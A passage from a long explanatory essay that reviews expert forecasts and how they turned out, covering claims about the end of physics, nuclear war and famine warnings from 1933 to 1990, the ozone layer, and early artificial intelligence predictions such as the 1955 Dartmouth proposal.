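That revolution did not come either, because most of the problems had solutions within the existing framework. Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carries off the missing energy, and in the late 1940s theorists learned to subtract the infinities. In less than ten years, leading physicists had wrongly expected both that physics would be finished and that its framework would be overthrown.

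### Dirac on the laws of chemistry

Dirac's own claim of completeness has held up much better. In a 1929 paper on atoms with many electrons, he wrote that the laws needed for "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were "completely known", and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". He set no date and left relativity aside as unfinished.

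Later accounts have exaggerated this claim too. The 1929 passage was about quantum mechanics in general, but in his 1980 lecture Hawking said it was about Dirac's relativistic equation for the electron, and changed "a large part of physics" to most of it. In a later lecture, *Godel and the End of Physics*, Hawking (2002) credited Dirac with including biology, which the passage does not mention.

A water molecule illustrates the difficulty that Dirac described. The quantum state of a molecule depends on the positions of all its electrons at once, and each position has three coordinates. Recording the state at ten points along every coordinate would take 10³ numbers for one electron and 10³⁰ for the ten electrons of a water molecule, far more than any computer can store.

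Dirac went on to ask for approximate methods, and these became a large field. The cosmologist Peebles, in *The physicists philosophy of physics*, gives two results that count in Dirac's favour. Physicists can calculate the binding energy of molecular hydrogen from close to first principles. Quantum theory also explains ammonia, in which the nitrogen atom is on both sides of the triangle of hydrogen atoms at once.

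Some philosophers of chemistry are more skeptical. Peebles quotes Baird, Scerri and McIntyre, who wrote in 2006 that the reducibility of chemistry to physics has never been much more than "an article of faith". It is true that nobody derives most of chemistry from quantum mechanics, but Dirac had said that this would be impractical. The missing derivations count against him only if some chemical fact conflicts with the laws, and chemists have not found one.

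Dirac wrongly thought that relativity had no importance for ordinary chemistry. In heavy atoms, the inner electrons move fast enough for relativistic effects to matter, and without those effects gold would look much like silver. His 1928 equation accounts for most of the correction.

### Hilbert's confidence and Gödel's theorem

David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his day, thought that every mathematical problem could be solved, but he did not think mathematics was nearly finished.

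In a speech at Königsberg on 8 September 1930, and in a short radio version, Hilbert attacked the slogan *ignorabimus*, "we shall never know", which the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond had coined in 1872 for certain riddles of nature. Hilbert ended with "We must know, we will know." Smith's *David Hilbert's Radio Address* reprints a passage from Paris in 1900 in which Hilbert had put the idea more exactly. He said that every definite problem must allow an exact settlement, either by an answer or by a proof that it cannot be solved as posed. He admitted that nobody had proved this.

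The day before the Königsberg speech, at another conference in the same city, the 24-year-old logician Kurt Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in a round-table discussion. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so explicit that a machine could check any proof. If such a system is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, and includes a modest amount of arithmetic, then its language contains statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

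The proof works by making arithmetic describe the system:

1. Give every formula and every proof a code number. "This is a proof of that formula" then becomes a statement about numbers.
2. Construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G.
3. Suppose the system proved G. It would then also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent.
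4. Suppose instead that it disproved G. It would then assert that a proof of G exists when there is none. Gödel ruled this out with an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 how to manage with consistency alone.

So a consistent system can neither prove nor disprove G, even though G is true. Adding G as an axiom settles G, but the enlarged system has an undecided sentence of its own. Gödel's second theorem shows that such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.

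In 1928 Hilbert had assumed that the standard axioms of arithmetic were complete, but these results showed that they are not. The second theorem also blocked, in its original form, his plan to prove by elementary finite reasoning that the axioms of mathematics never lead to a contradiction. Gerhard Gentzen did prove the consistency of arithmetic in 1936 by using a stronger kind of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel* explains how the verdict on Hilbert's programme changes if one accepts wider methods as "finitary".

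The slogan is compatible with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the theorem shows only that a given system leaves some truths unproved, though people often misread it as showing that some truths cannot be proved at all. Another system may prove them. For example, Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero, does not follow from the usual axioms of arithmetic, but Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 with stronger ones.

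Hilbert's 1900 wording also allowed for negative results. The tenth problem on his list asked for a general method to decide whether any given equation of a certain type has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists, which settles the problem by Hilbert's own rule. Other problems on the list have had positive answers.

The continuum hypothesis, first on Hilbert's list, is a harder case. It states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. In 1963 Paul Cohen completed the proof that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove it, and mathematicians still disagree about whether it is true, false or neither. Gödel was inclined to think that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, so his view was closer to Hilbert's than most retellings suggest.

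### Hawking's deadline

In a 1980 lecture, Hawking asked "Is the end in sight for theoretical physics?" He suggested that by about the end of the century physicists might have a complete, consistent and unified theory that would describe all possible observations. He called this "cautious optimism". Johnston's *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics* (2018), a look back through the archive of the magazine that printed the lecture, summarizes his answer as "maybe".

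He knew that such predictions had failed before, and cited Born's and a belief around 1900 that continuum mechanics would explain everything. Although he took this record seriously, he relied on an unsourced anecdote about Born and a simplified account of 1900, when physicists were in fact arguing over the foundations of their field.

Hawking's main argument began from theorists' recent success in unifying electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, and in developing a similar theory of the strong force, which binds quarks. The strengths of these forces change with energy, and when extrapolated they become equal at about 10²⁴ electron volts. An obvious objection was that physicists had found a new layer of structure every time they reached higher energies, first atoms, then nuclei, then quarks, and the layers might never stop. Hawking answered that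 at about 10²⁸ electron volts gravity should make space and time themselves lose their smooth structure, leaving no room for anything smaller.

This is a reason to think that the sequence ends, but it hardly supports expecting the end within twenty years, because experiments at the time had reached only about 10¹⁰ electron volts. Hawking conceded that it might seem naive to assume only one or two more layers in the enormous gap between that energy and the end of the sequence.

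His candidate was N = 8 supergravity. Supergravity extends Einstein's theory of gravity by adding symmetries that pair the particles of matter with the particles that carry forces, and N is the number of those symmetries. When N = 8, the theory must contain exactly one graviton, which carries gravity, and 162 other particles. The theory seemed likely to be free of the infinities that spoiled other attempts, and it had no adjustable numbers.

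N=8 supergravity also failed to match the known particles. *N=8 Supergravity, and beyond* (2024) describes how Murray Gell-Mann, who had proposed quarks, tried to fit the theory's symmetries to the strong force and electromagnetism before the theory had been fully constructed. The attempt failed at once because the theory contained kinds of matter particles that nobody has observed. Hawking hoped that quarks and other familiar particles would turn out to be made of the theory's own particles.

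Theorists abandoned the candidate in the mid-1980s without refuting it. Hawking recalled in 2002 that people "suddenly lost confidence" in 1985 that its infinities would cancel. By one estimate, checking this would have taken a good graduate student 300 years. Theorists changed their minds because Edward Witten declared that string theory, in which particles are vibrations of tiny loops, was the true quantum theory of gravity. Calculations in 2009 found that the infinities do cancel through the first four levels of approximation.

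Theories meant to unify the other three forces could be tested more clearly, because they implied that protons decay, with a lifetime of around 10³¹ years. Experimenters have since watched huge tanks of water for this decay without seeing it. The lower limit on the proton's lifetime, for the kind of decay considered most likely, is now above 10³⁴ years, which rules out the simplest of these theories.

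Hawking first gave up his date for a final theory, and later gave up on the theory itself. In the late 1990s, in *The Theory of Everything*, he told an audience that physicists would not quite reach one by the end of the century. White (2002) noted in *Stephen Hawking* that Hawking was still announcing the end, but wrote, "Ten years on, the end doesn't look any closer." In 2002 Hawking said "I have changed my mind" about whether physicists would ever be able to write down an ultimate theory in full, and added that he was glad.

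His first reason was that string theory and supergravity had turned out to be parts of a larger structure, M-theory, a patchwork of theories that each work only under certain conditions. His second was an analogy with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe, so a complete theory would have to refer to itself, and he expected any such theory to be inconsistent or incomplete.

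The patchwork is a better reason than Gödel's theorem to doubt that physicists will find a final theory. The theorem limits what people can deduce from a set of axioms, but it does not stop them from writing down the correct axioms. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page even though nobody can work out every game.

Hawking ended the 1980 lecture with a second forecast, which got less attention and was also too early. He extrapolated the progress of computers and thought it "quite possible" that they would take over theoretical physics altogether, perhaps in little more than twenty years.

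### Weinberg, Horgan and two kinds of ending

Steven Weinberg, who shared a Nobel Prize for the unification of electromagnetism and the weak force, made the fullest case for a final theory in his 1992 book *Dreams of a Final Theory*. *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything* (2023) quotes his narrow definition of "final", by which such a theory would end the ancient search for principles "that cannot be explained in terms of deeper principles". Other science would go on as before, and Weinberg pointed out that the theory would not even improve weather forecasts.

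Weinberg argued that explanations converge. The question of why chalk is white leads to how its molecules absorb light, then to the quantum mechanics of electrons, then to the theory of elementary particles. Questions about stars or living cells lead back to the same few principles. He took this as a sign of a common source, though he allowed that physicists might be centuries from finding it. He was also arguing for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993.

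Convergence is evidence that the laws are connected, but explanations can converge for a long way without reaching a final one. The philosopher Karl Popper, whom Peebles quotes, saw no reason to think that deeper theories would ever stop replacing earlier ones.

The journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the greatest discoveries, such as evolution, the structure of DNA, relativity, quantum mechanics and the big bang, were already in the past. He expected researchers to fill in details and find applications. Those who wanted more would turn to what he called "ironic science", speculation such as string theory that no experiment could confirm.

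Richard Feynman had expected something similar in 1964. *On the Concept of Law in Physics* (2013) quotes him as saying that his was the age of discovering the fundamental laws, and "that day will never come again". The chapter *Theories of Everything* (2012) discusses the same view and compares physics with the exploration of the globe, which could happen only once. Horgan's version concerned the completion of large discoveries and did not require anyone to find a final theory.

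Many physicists disliked the idea that science was ending. Times Higher Education reported that Hawking, in a 1997 Cambridge lecture for the centenary of the electron, disagreed with the charge that physics was dead because it had become a mathematical game unrelated to experiment. Philip Anderson, who studied solids and liquids, coined the word "Horganism" for the belief that science was about to end. His more substantial answer was that large systems follow laws of their own that nobody could have guessed from the laws of their parts. If he was right, physicists could complete particle physics and still leave most of the interesting questions in physics open.

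In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory of all the forces, and he won. His wider claim is harder to judge, because he never said how large a discovery would count against it.

### Accelerating expansion and the lasting Standard Model

The best test of that claim came in 1998, two years after Horgan's book. Two teams measuring exploding stars in distant galaxies found them fainter, and therefore farther away, than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe. The expansion is speeding up. Physicists attribute this to "dark energy", which makes up about 70% of the energy in the universe, but nobody knows what it is. The discovery fits within the big bang theory, but it is too large to count as a detail.

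The simplest description of dark energy is a term that Einstein added to his equations in 1917 and later withdrew. In a 1991 lecture, Hawking still described the term as Einstein's greatest mistake. A few theorists had continued to consider it, including Weinberg, who argued in 1987 that it might be small but not zero, since a large one would have prevented galaxies from forming. Hawking's 1980 account of what a complete theory had to explain includes neither accelerating expansion nor dark matter, the unseen material that holds galaxies together. In 1998, an experiment in Japan showed that neutrinos have mass, which the original Standard Model did not allow for.

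That model, which theorists had assembled by the mid-1970s, combines the theory of the weak force and electromagnetism with the theory of the strong force. Hawking reported in 1980 that most physicists were confident it would pass its next tests, and it did. Experimenters found the W and Z particles in 1983, the top quark in 1995 and the Higgs boson in 2012. The model still leaves out gravity, and by Hawking's count it contains 24 numbers that physicists must measure because no theory predicts them.

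The predictions that set dates failed, and so did the claims to have a complete theory. The specific laws have lasted, at least within the range where physicists had tested them. Peebles describes how older theories usually survive as limiting cases of the theories that replace them. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism fails inside atoms, but it is a limiting case of the quantum theory that replaced it, which is in turn a limiting case of the Standard Model. Michelson would have been nearly right if he had claimed only that the laws known in 1899 would continue to hold within the range where they had been tested.

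Physicists now argue less about when a final theory will arrive than about how to recognise one. Peebles treats it only as an "asymptotic goal", which research may approach without reaching. He worries about a theory so elegant that physicists feel compelled to accept it even though no experiment can test its special predictions, which would leave them no check against fooling themselves. *On the Concept of Law in Physics* allows for a complete theory this century, but also for a stalemate in which experiments become too slow to decide between the candidates.

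Scholars disagree even about what a final theory would be. *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* (2025) proposes that if one exists and has a mathematical form, one of its solutions would be identical with physical reality, whereas every existing theory only approximates it. In 1992 Hawking held that a theory is just a model for describing observations, and that it makes no sense to ask whether it corresponds to reality. On his view, physicists could have a complete theory as soon as one model fitted everything they could observe, but it would stop being complete if a new instrument detected something the model didn't fit.

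## Nuclear war and famine as the test of one generation, 1933 to 1990

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association in Leicester that nobody should expect to get power from atoms. In the same speech he recalled that Lord Kelvin had declared the atom indestructible at a meeting in Leicester in 1907, a claim physicists had since disproved by transmuting many atoms.

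### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's chain reaction

The blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the report in *The Times* of Rutherford's remark that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". The post also defends Rutherford, who was discussing an accelerator that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently built to fire protons at light atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the machine consumed much more energy than it produced.

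This defence works for the version in *The Times*, but less well for the one in A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, where Rutherford said that physicists could not control atomic energy well enough for commercial use and were "not likely ever to be able to do so".

According to the same post, the historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay it. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* mentions that Rutherford did fear people might release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. But the public record would look much the same whether he was deceiving people or honestly mistaken, and either way the best-qualified person in the world gave the public a bad forecast.

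Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, read about the speech in London. He recalled much later that he was waiting at a traffic light on Southampton Row when he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. The neutron, discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each step would double the number of neutrons. Eighty doublings would produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, enough to split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

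Szilard did not know of any such element. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied partly on a particle made of two neutrons, which nobody had found. He favoured beryllium as a fuel, but it looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He had read an H. G. Wells novel about a war with atomic bombs, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Other physicists showed little interest, which was reasonable before the discovery of fission in December 1938.

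Even after fission was discovered, Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a web page that uses the story to argue about the danger of AI, recounts that when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Wattenberg (1993) points out in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* that Fermi himself ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the "moonshine" speech.

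The experts were wrong to dismiss this idea. But people retell the story because the missing element was found. Inventors whose schemes needed an element that does not exist have mostly been forgotten, so this case can't show how often experts are wrong when they dismiss an idea.

### The Franck Report and its deadline

In June 1945, five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists on the bomb project in Chicago, including Szilard, sent the US government a secret warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against a surprise attack on Japan and suggested demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust that countries would need to control the weapon together.

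The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It said other nations might take "three or four years" to overcome the American head start and "8 or 10 years" to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American intelligence experts did much worse than the report and "badly underestimated" Soviet speed, according to Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013).

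The committee underestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would become more powerful. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the first test reached that yield the following month. The hydrogen bomb of 1952 was about 500 times stronger.

The Franck Report's political forecast has held up less well. Franck and his colleagues thought an arms race was likely to lead to war, because a country that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. If international control failed, the only other protection they knew of was to scatter America's cities and industries across the country. International control failed and Americans did not scatter their cities, but no nuclear war followed. The committee had expected retaliation to be difficult, but by the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles in submarines and hardened silos that could survive a surprise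 attack, which removed much of the reason to strike first.

The report also argued that the decision could not wait, because the way the bomb was first revealed would be of "great, perhaps fateful importance". The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks later, and talks on international control broke down in 1946. By then it was too late to achieve the committee's main aim of preventing an arms race, if that had ever been possible (Stalin already had a bomb programme). But several lesser aims, which involved limiting the race, could still be achieved years later. The superpowers agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere in 1963, most countries accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968, and limits on missiles followed in 1972.

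### Forecasts with dates, 1946 to 1979

Many of the same scientists soon took their case to the public. *One World or None*, a 1946 collection with essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and Szilard, presented only two outcomes in its title. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima, described what one bomb would do to Manhattan.

In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that by 2000, barring some unforeseeable event, the world would have reached one of three conditions: human extinction, barbarism after an enormous loss of life, or a world government that alone held the major weapons. The political scientist John Mueller quotes him in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*.

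None of these happened. Russell's exception partly excuses him, but a long armed standoff was foreseeable, since the world was already in one. By leaving it out, he made world government look like the only way to survive. That reasoning was dangerous, and in the late 1940s Russell had suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control.

John von Neumann, a mathematician who sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, was more careful in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He argued that faster technology had always spread its effects over larger areas, and that the world was now running out of area. He expected the resulting crisis to develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980. He wrote that the globe was "dangerously small" for the explosive power that would be available by then, but he thought it would be "presumptuous" to say firmly whether war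 would come.

The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from under 3,000 in 1955 to more than 50,000 in 1980, so von Neumann was right that the means of destruction would grow. His forecast is hard to prove wrong, though, because he predicted a danger rather than an event. He did not think governments could remove the danger by banning particular technologies, because the technologies and the sciences behind them were too intertwined. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure" and put his hope in a long series of small, correct decisions.

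In a speech to American scientists in December 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

Mueller's summary leaves out Snow's conditions. Snow was describing a future in which the powers reached no agreement on tests, the arms race sped up, and China and several other states had bombs within six years. China tested a bomb in 1964. The powers agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, but they kept testing underground and building weapons. Most of these conditions were therefore met, and the bombs still did not go off. The closest events were the crashes of American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

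Snow reasoned that if enough states made enough weapons, accident, folly or madness would eventually set some off. Any steady risk does approach certainty over a long enough period, but not necessarily within ten years. An event with a steady yearly risk is 99% likely within a decade only if that risk is about 37%, and Snow offered no evidence for a figure like that.

Specialists in strategy and foreign policy also sounded sure. In the same article, Mueller quotes Herman Kahn, who considered decades of coexistence with an unchecked arms race "most unlikely", and Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979, ten years before the Berlin Wall fell, saw the world heading "ineluctably" for a strategic nuclear war.

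### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known warning of the period, the Doomsday Clock, gives no date for catastrophe. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, went on to edit the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in 1947 its first magazine cover showed a clock at seven minutes to midnight. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose the time because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

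Rabinowitch moved the hand to three minutes to midnight after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, but the magazine told readers that it did not mean "doomsday is near". The hand went to two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs, and the magazine wrote that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" remained before atomic explosions struck midnight for Western civilisation. According to Lifehacker's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018), Rabinowitch, the editor, set the Clock until 1973. A board of experts has set it since, consulting a second board that includes Nobel laureates.

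The board that sets the Doomsday Clock discusses the year's events and trends and agrees on a time. It publishes its reasons but no formula, and the minutes do not stand for probabilities. The clock's greatest distance from midnight was 17 minutes, announced in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new era* (1991) after the superpowers agreed to cut their arsenals. The board began to consider climate change in 2007. Between them, the magazine's editor and the board have moved the hand 27 times since 1947.

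The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists last set the Doomsday Clock on 27 January 2026, at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin's board cites three conflicts involving nuclear powers, the coming expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, climate change, biological threats and the military use of AI. The next announcement is due in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

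Nobody can score the Clock as a forecast, because the board has never said what probability of catastrophe a setting represents. If 85 seconds meant a 5% chance within a year, for example, decades of settings would eventually show whether the board was well calibrated. Comparisons across time are also doubtful, because the Clock once measured the danger of nuclear war and now combines several dangers. It is more useful as a record of whether a group of worried experts thought events were getting better or worse. It has stood at two minutes or less since 2018, and this may contribute to alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to repeated warnings.

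### The near misses of 1962 and 1983

The Clock stood at seven minutes throughout 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and its next move was backwards, to twelve.

On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface near Cuba. The ships' crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to an officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners doubt that the captain came so close to firing.

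According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviets would have gone to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, who also took part in the discussions, thought the risk was much smaller, though still too large for comfort. During the crisis, neither man knew about the torpedo, or that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion.

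On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations were very bad. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and that the new system was unreliable. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

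Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, though the evidence does not establish this as firmly as people often claim. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch even though ground radar would have shown nothing. But they would have had only minutes to decide.

A nuclear war would have been catastrophic. According to The Economist's *What would nuclear war look like in the 21st century?*, the United States had around 18,000 nuclear weapons in 1960, and its plan for using them would have killed hundreds of millions of people.

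### How much survival proves

The absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the danger was small. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was the same in each of the 41 years from the first Soviet test to 1990.

| Chance of war in each year | Chance of no war in 41 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 1.3% |

Peace over that period rules out Snow's 37% and is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%. Peace was about 70 times more likely if the yearly risk was 0.1% than if it was 10%. But it was only about 1.5 times more likely at 0.1% than at 1%, so it is weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1%, which would have meant a one-in-three chance of nuclear war by 1990.

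These figures assume that someone would have survived a war to record it. Anyone looking back will find that humanity survived, whether the risk of extinction was tiny or enormous, so survival seems to be little evidence of how large that risk was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Some philosophers think survival is evidence about how great the risk was. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, survivors might reasonably suspect that the risk had been low.

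The dispute matters less for the Cold War, because most nuclear wars would have left many survivors. A single bomb on a single city, which is roughly what Snow predicted, would have left billions of people alive. The shadow hides only wars that would have killed everyone or nearly everyone. For all other wars the table applies, and it is consistent with a wide range of risks.

The main argument that the risk was low is deterrence. If each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, starting a war is suicide, and leaders who want to live will avoid it. Kennedy and Khrushchev did back down in 1962. Mueller goes further and argues that nuclear weapons were hardly needed to prevent war, because the leaders who had come through the Second World War did not want another. His book *Atomic Obsession* describes decades of "consistently unfulfilled" worst cases. In his review of the book,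 *Or: how I learned to stop worrying*, the political scientist Robert Jervis called the fact "that we are still here" the most startling characteristic of the era.

Deterrence gives leaders a reason not to choose nuclear war, but it does not rule out a war that starts by mistake. In the 1962 near miss, a submarine captain believed that war had begun, and in the 1983 one, a satellite mistook sunlight for missiles. An optimist can answer that several safeguards stood between each mistake and a war, and that they worked. The disagreement is over how likely they were to work every time, and two or three well-documented cases are too few to settle it.

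### Ehrlich's famines

Warnings about famine are easier to check than warnings about nuclear war, because people survive famines and record the deaths. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" even if crash programmes began immediately, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

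The famines of the 1970s and 1980s killed perhaps five million people. The worst were in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, where war and government policy caused much of the hunger. The world's death rate fell from about 12 per thousand people a year in the late 1960s to about 9 by 1990, while the population grew from 3.5 billion to 5.3 billion. The largest famine of the century had already happened in China, where Mao's policies starved roughly 30 million people between 1959 and 1961. Few outsiders knew the scale of it when Ehrlich wrote.

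Ehrlich later defended the book by pointing out, correctly, that chronic hunger and the diseases it worsens had killed far more people than famines had. The book's forecast of a rising death rate was still wrong.

He was right that the population would grow quickly, but wrong about food. Ordinary wheat grows tall and falls over when farmers fertilise it heavily. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, had crossed it with a Japanese dwarf variety to produce short, stiff plants that could carry much heavier heads of grain. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, and new rice varieties spread at about the same time. This became known as the Green Revolution.

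So the remedy, new crop varieties, was already in the fields when Ehrlich's book came out. He knew of them but doubted that they would work in time. He also endorsed a proposal to stop sending food to countries it considered beyond help, including India. If governments had followed this advice, his forecast might have helped cause the famine it described.

In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Borlaug said that the new crops were only a temporary success and provided a breathing space of perhaps three decades.

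In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made an imaginary purchase of $200 of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, after inflation, was higher in September 1990, and Ehrlich's side would pay if it was lower. All five became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

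Simon was partly lucky, because metal prices were high in 1980. Later researchers who reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metal prices also don't measure hunger. The bet deserves its fame mainly because the two sides agreed in advance on a date and a measure, which very few people who warn of peril do.

### Ozone and the self-defeating warning

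When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can always say that the warning prevented it. Warnings did prevent a disaster for the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and that case shows what evidence such a claim needs.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

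Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first cut CFC production and, after amendments, ended nearly all of it.

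The predicted global disaster did not come. Several facts show that the warning was not a false alarm:

- Chemists could confirm the mechanism without waiting for the disaster, and aircraft measured high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) inside the ozone hole in 1987.
- Damage had begun before governments acted.
- The treaty removed the cause that the warning had named. Chlorine from these gases peaked in the lower atmosphere in the early 1990s and then declined, and the ozone layer has started to recover.
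- When somebody broke the rules, the trend changed. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline of one gas, CFC-11, had slowed, and other researchers traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. After a crackdown there, emissions dropped again.

A NASA-led team calculated in 2009 that without regulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. That estimate depends on a model, but the model's chemistry has passed many other tests.

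Ehrlich's forecast fails the same test. Borlaug had begun his breeding work in 1944, so Ehrlich's book cannot have prompted it. Older fears of hunger did help to attract funding for that work, so those earlier warnings can plausibly be called self-defeating. But Ehrlich had said that no programme could prevent the famines, and a forecast that a disaster is unavoidable is wrong if action prevents it. Molina and Rowland, by contrast, said what would happen if people kept releasing CFCs, so a ban on CFCs did not make their forecast wrong.

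The nuclear warnings are harder to classify. Fear of war led to action, including a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963 and stronger locks on weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits public opposition in Western Europe with inspiring the 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles. These measures probably made war less likely. But nobody can measure the yearly chance of nuclear war the way chemists measure chlorine in the air, so it remains uncertain how much danger there was and how much of it the warnings removed.

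## Forecasts of thinking machines and how they turned out, 1955 to today

Forecasts about machines are easier to check than warnings about nuclear war, because by the stated date a machine either can do the job or can't. The founders of artificial intelligence research gave dates for several of their forecasts, and most of those dates passed decades ago.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955, four researchers sought funding for a workshop at Dartmouth College the next summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. The researchers wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" in "one or more of these problems"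 in a single summer.

The proposal promised much less than the thinking machine by September that some retellings describe, and the group arguably delivered what it had promised. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth in 1956 with a program that proved theorems in logic, although they had written it beforehand. But fifty years later John McCarthy said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought".

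The proposal's claim about computing power has held up less well. McCarthy and colleagues allowed that existing computers might be too slow and small, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the main problem was that people could not yet write programs that made full use of the machines. In 1961 Marvin Minsky still considered it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A smartphone from 2015 is about three million times faster than an IBM 704, and the systems that eventually learned to use language needed far more computing power than a phone has. Nobody has found a program that would let a 704 do what Minsky described, though nobody can prove that such a program is impossible.

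### Predictions for ten and twenty years ahead

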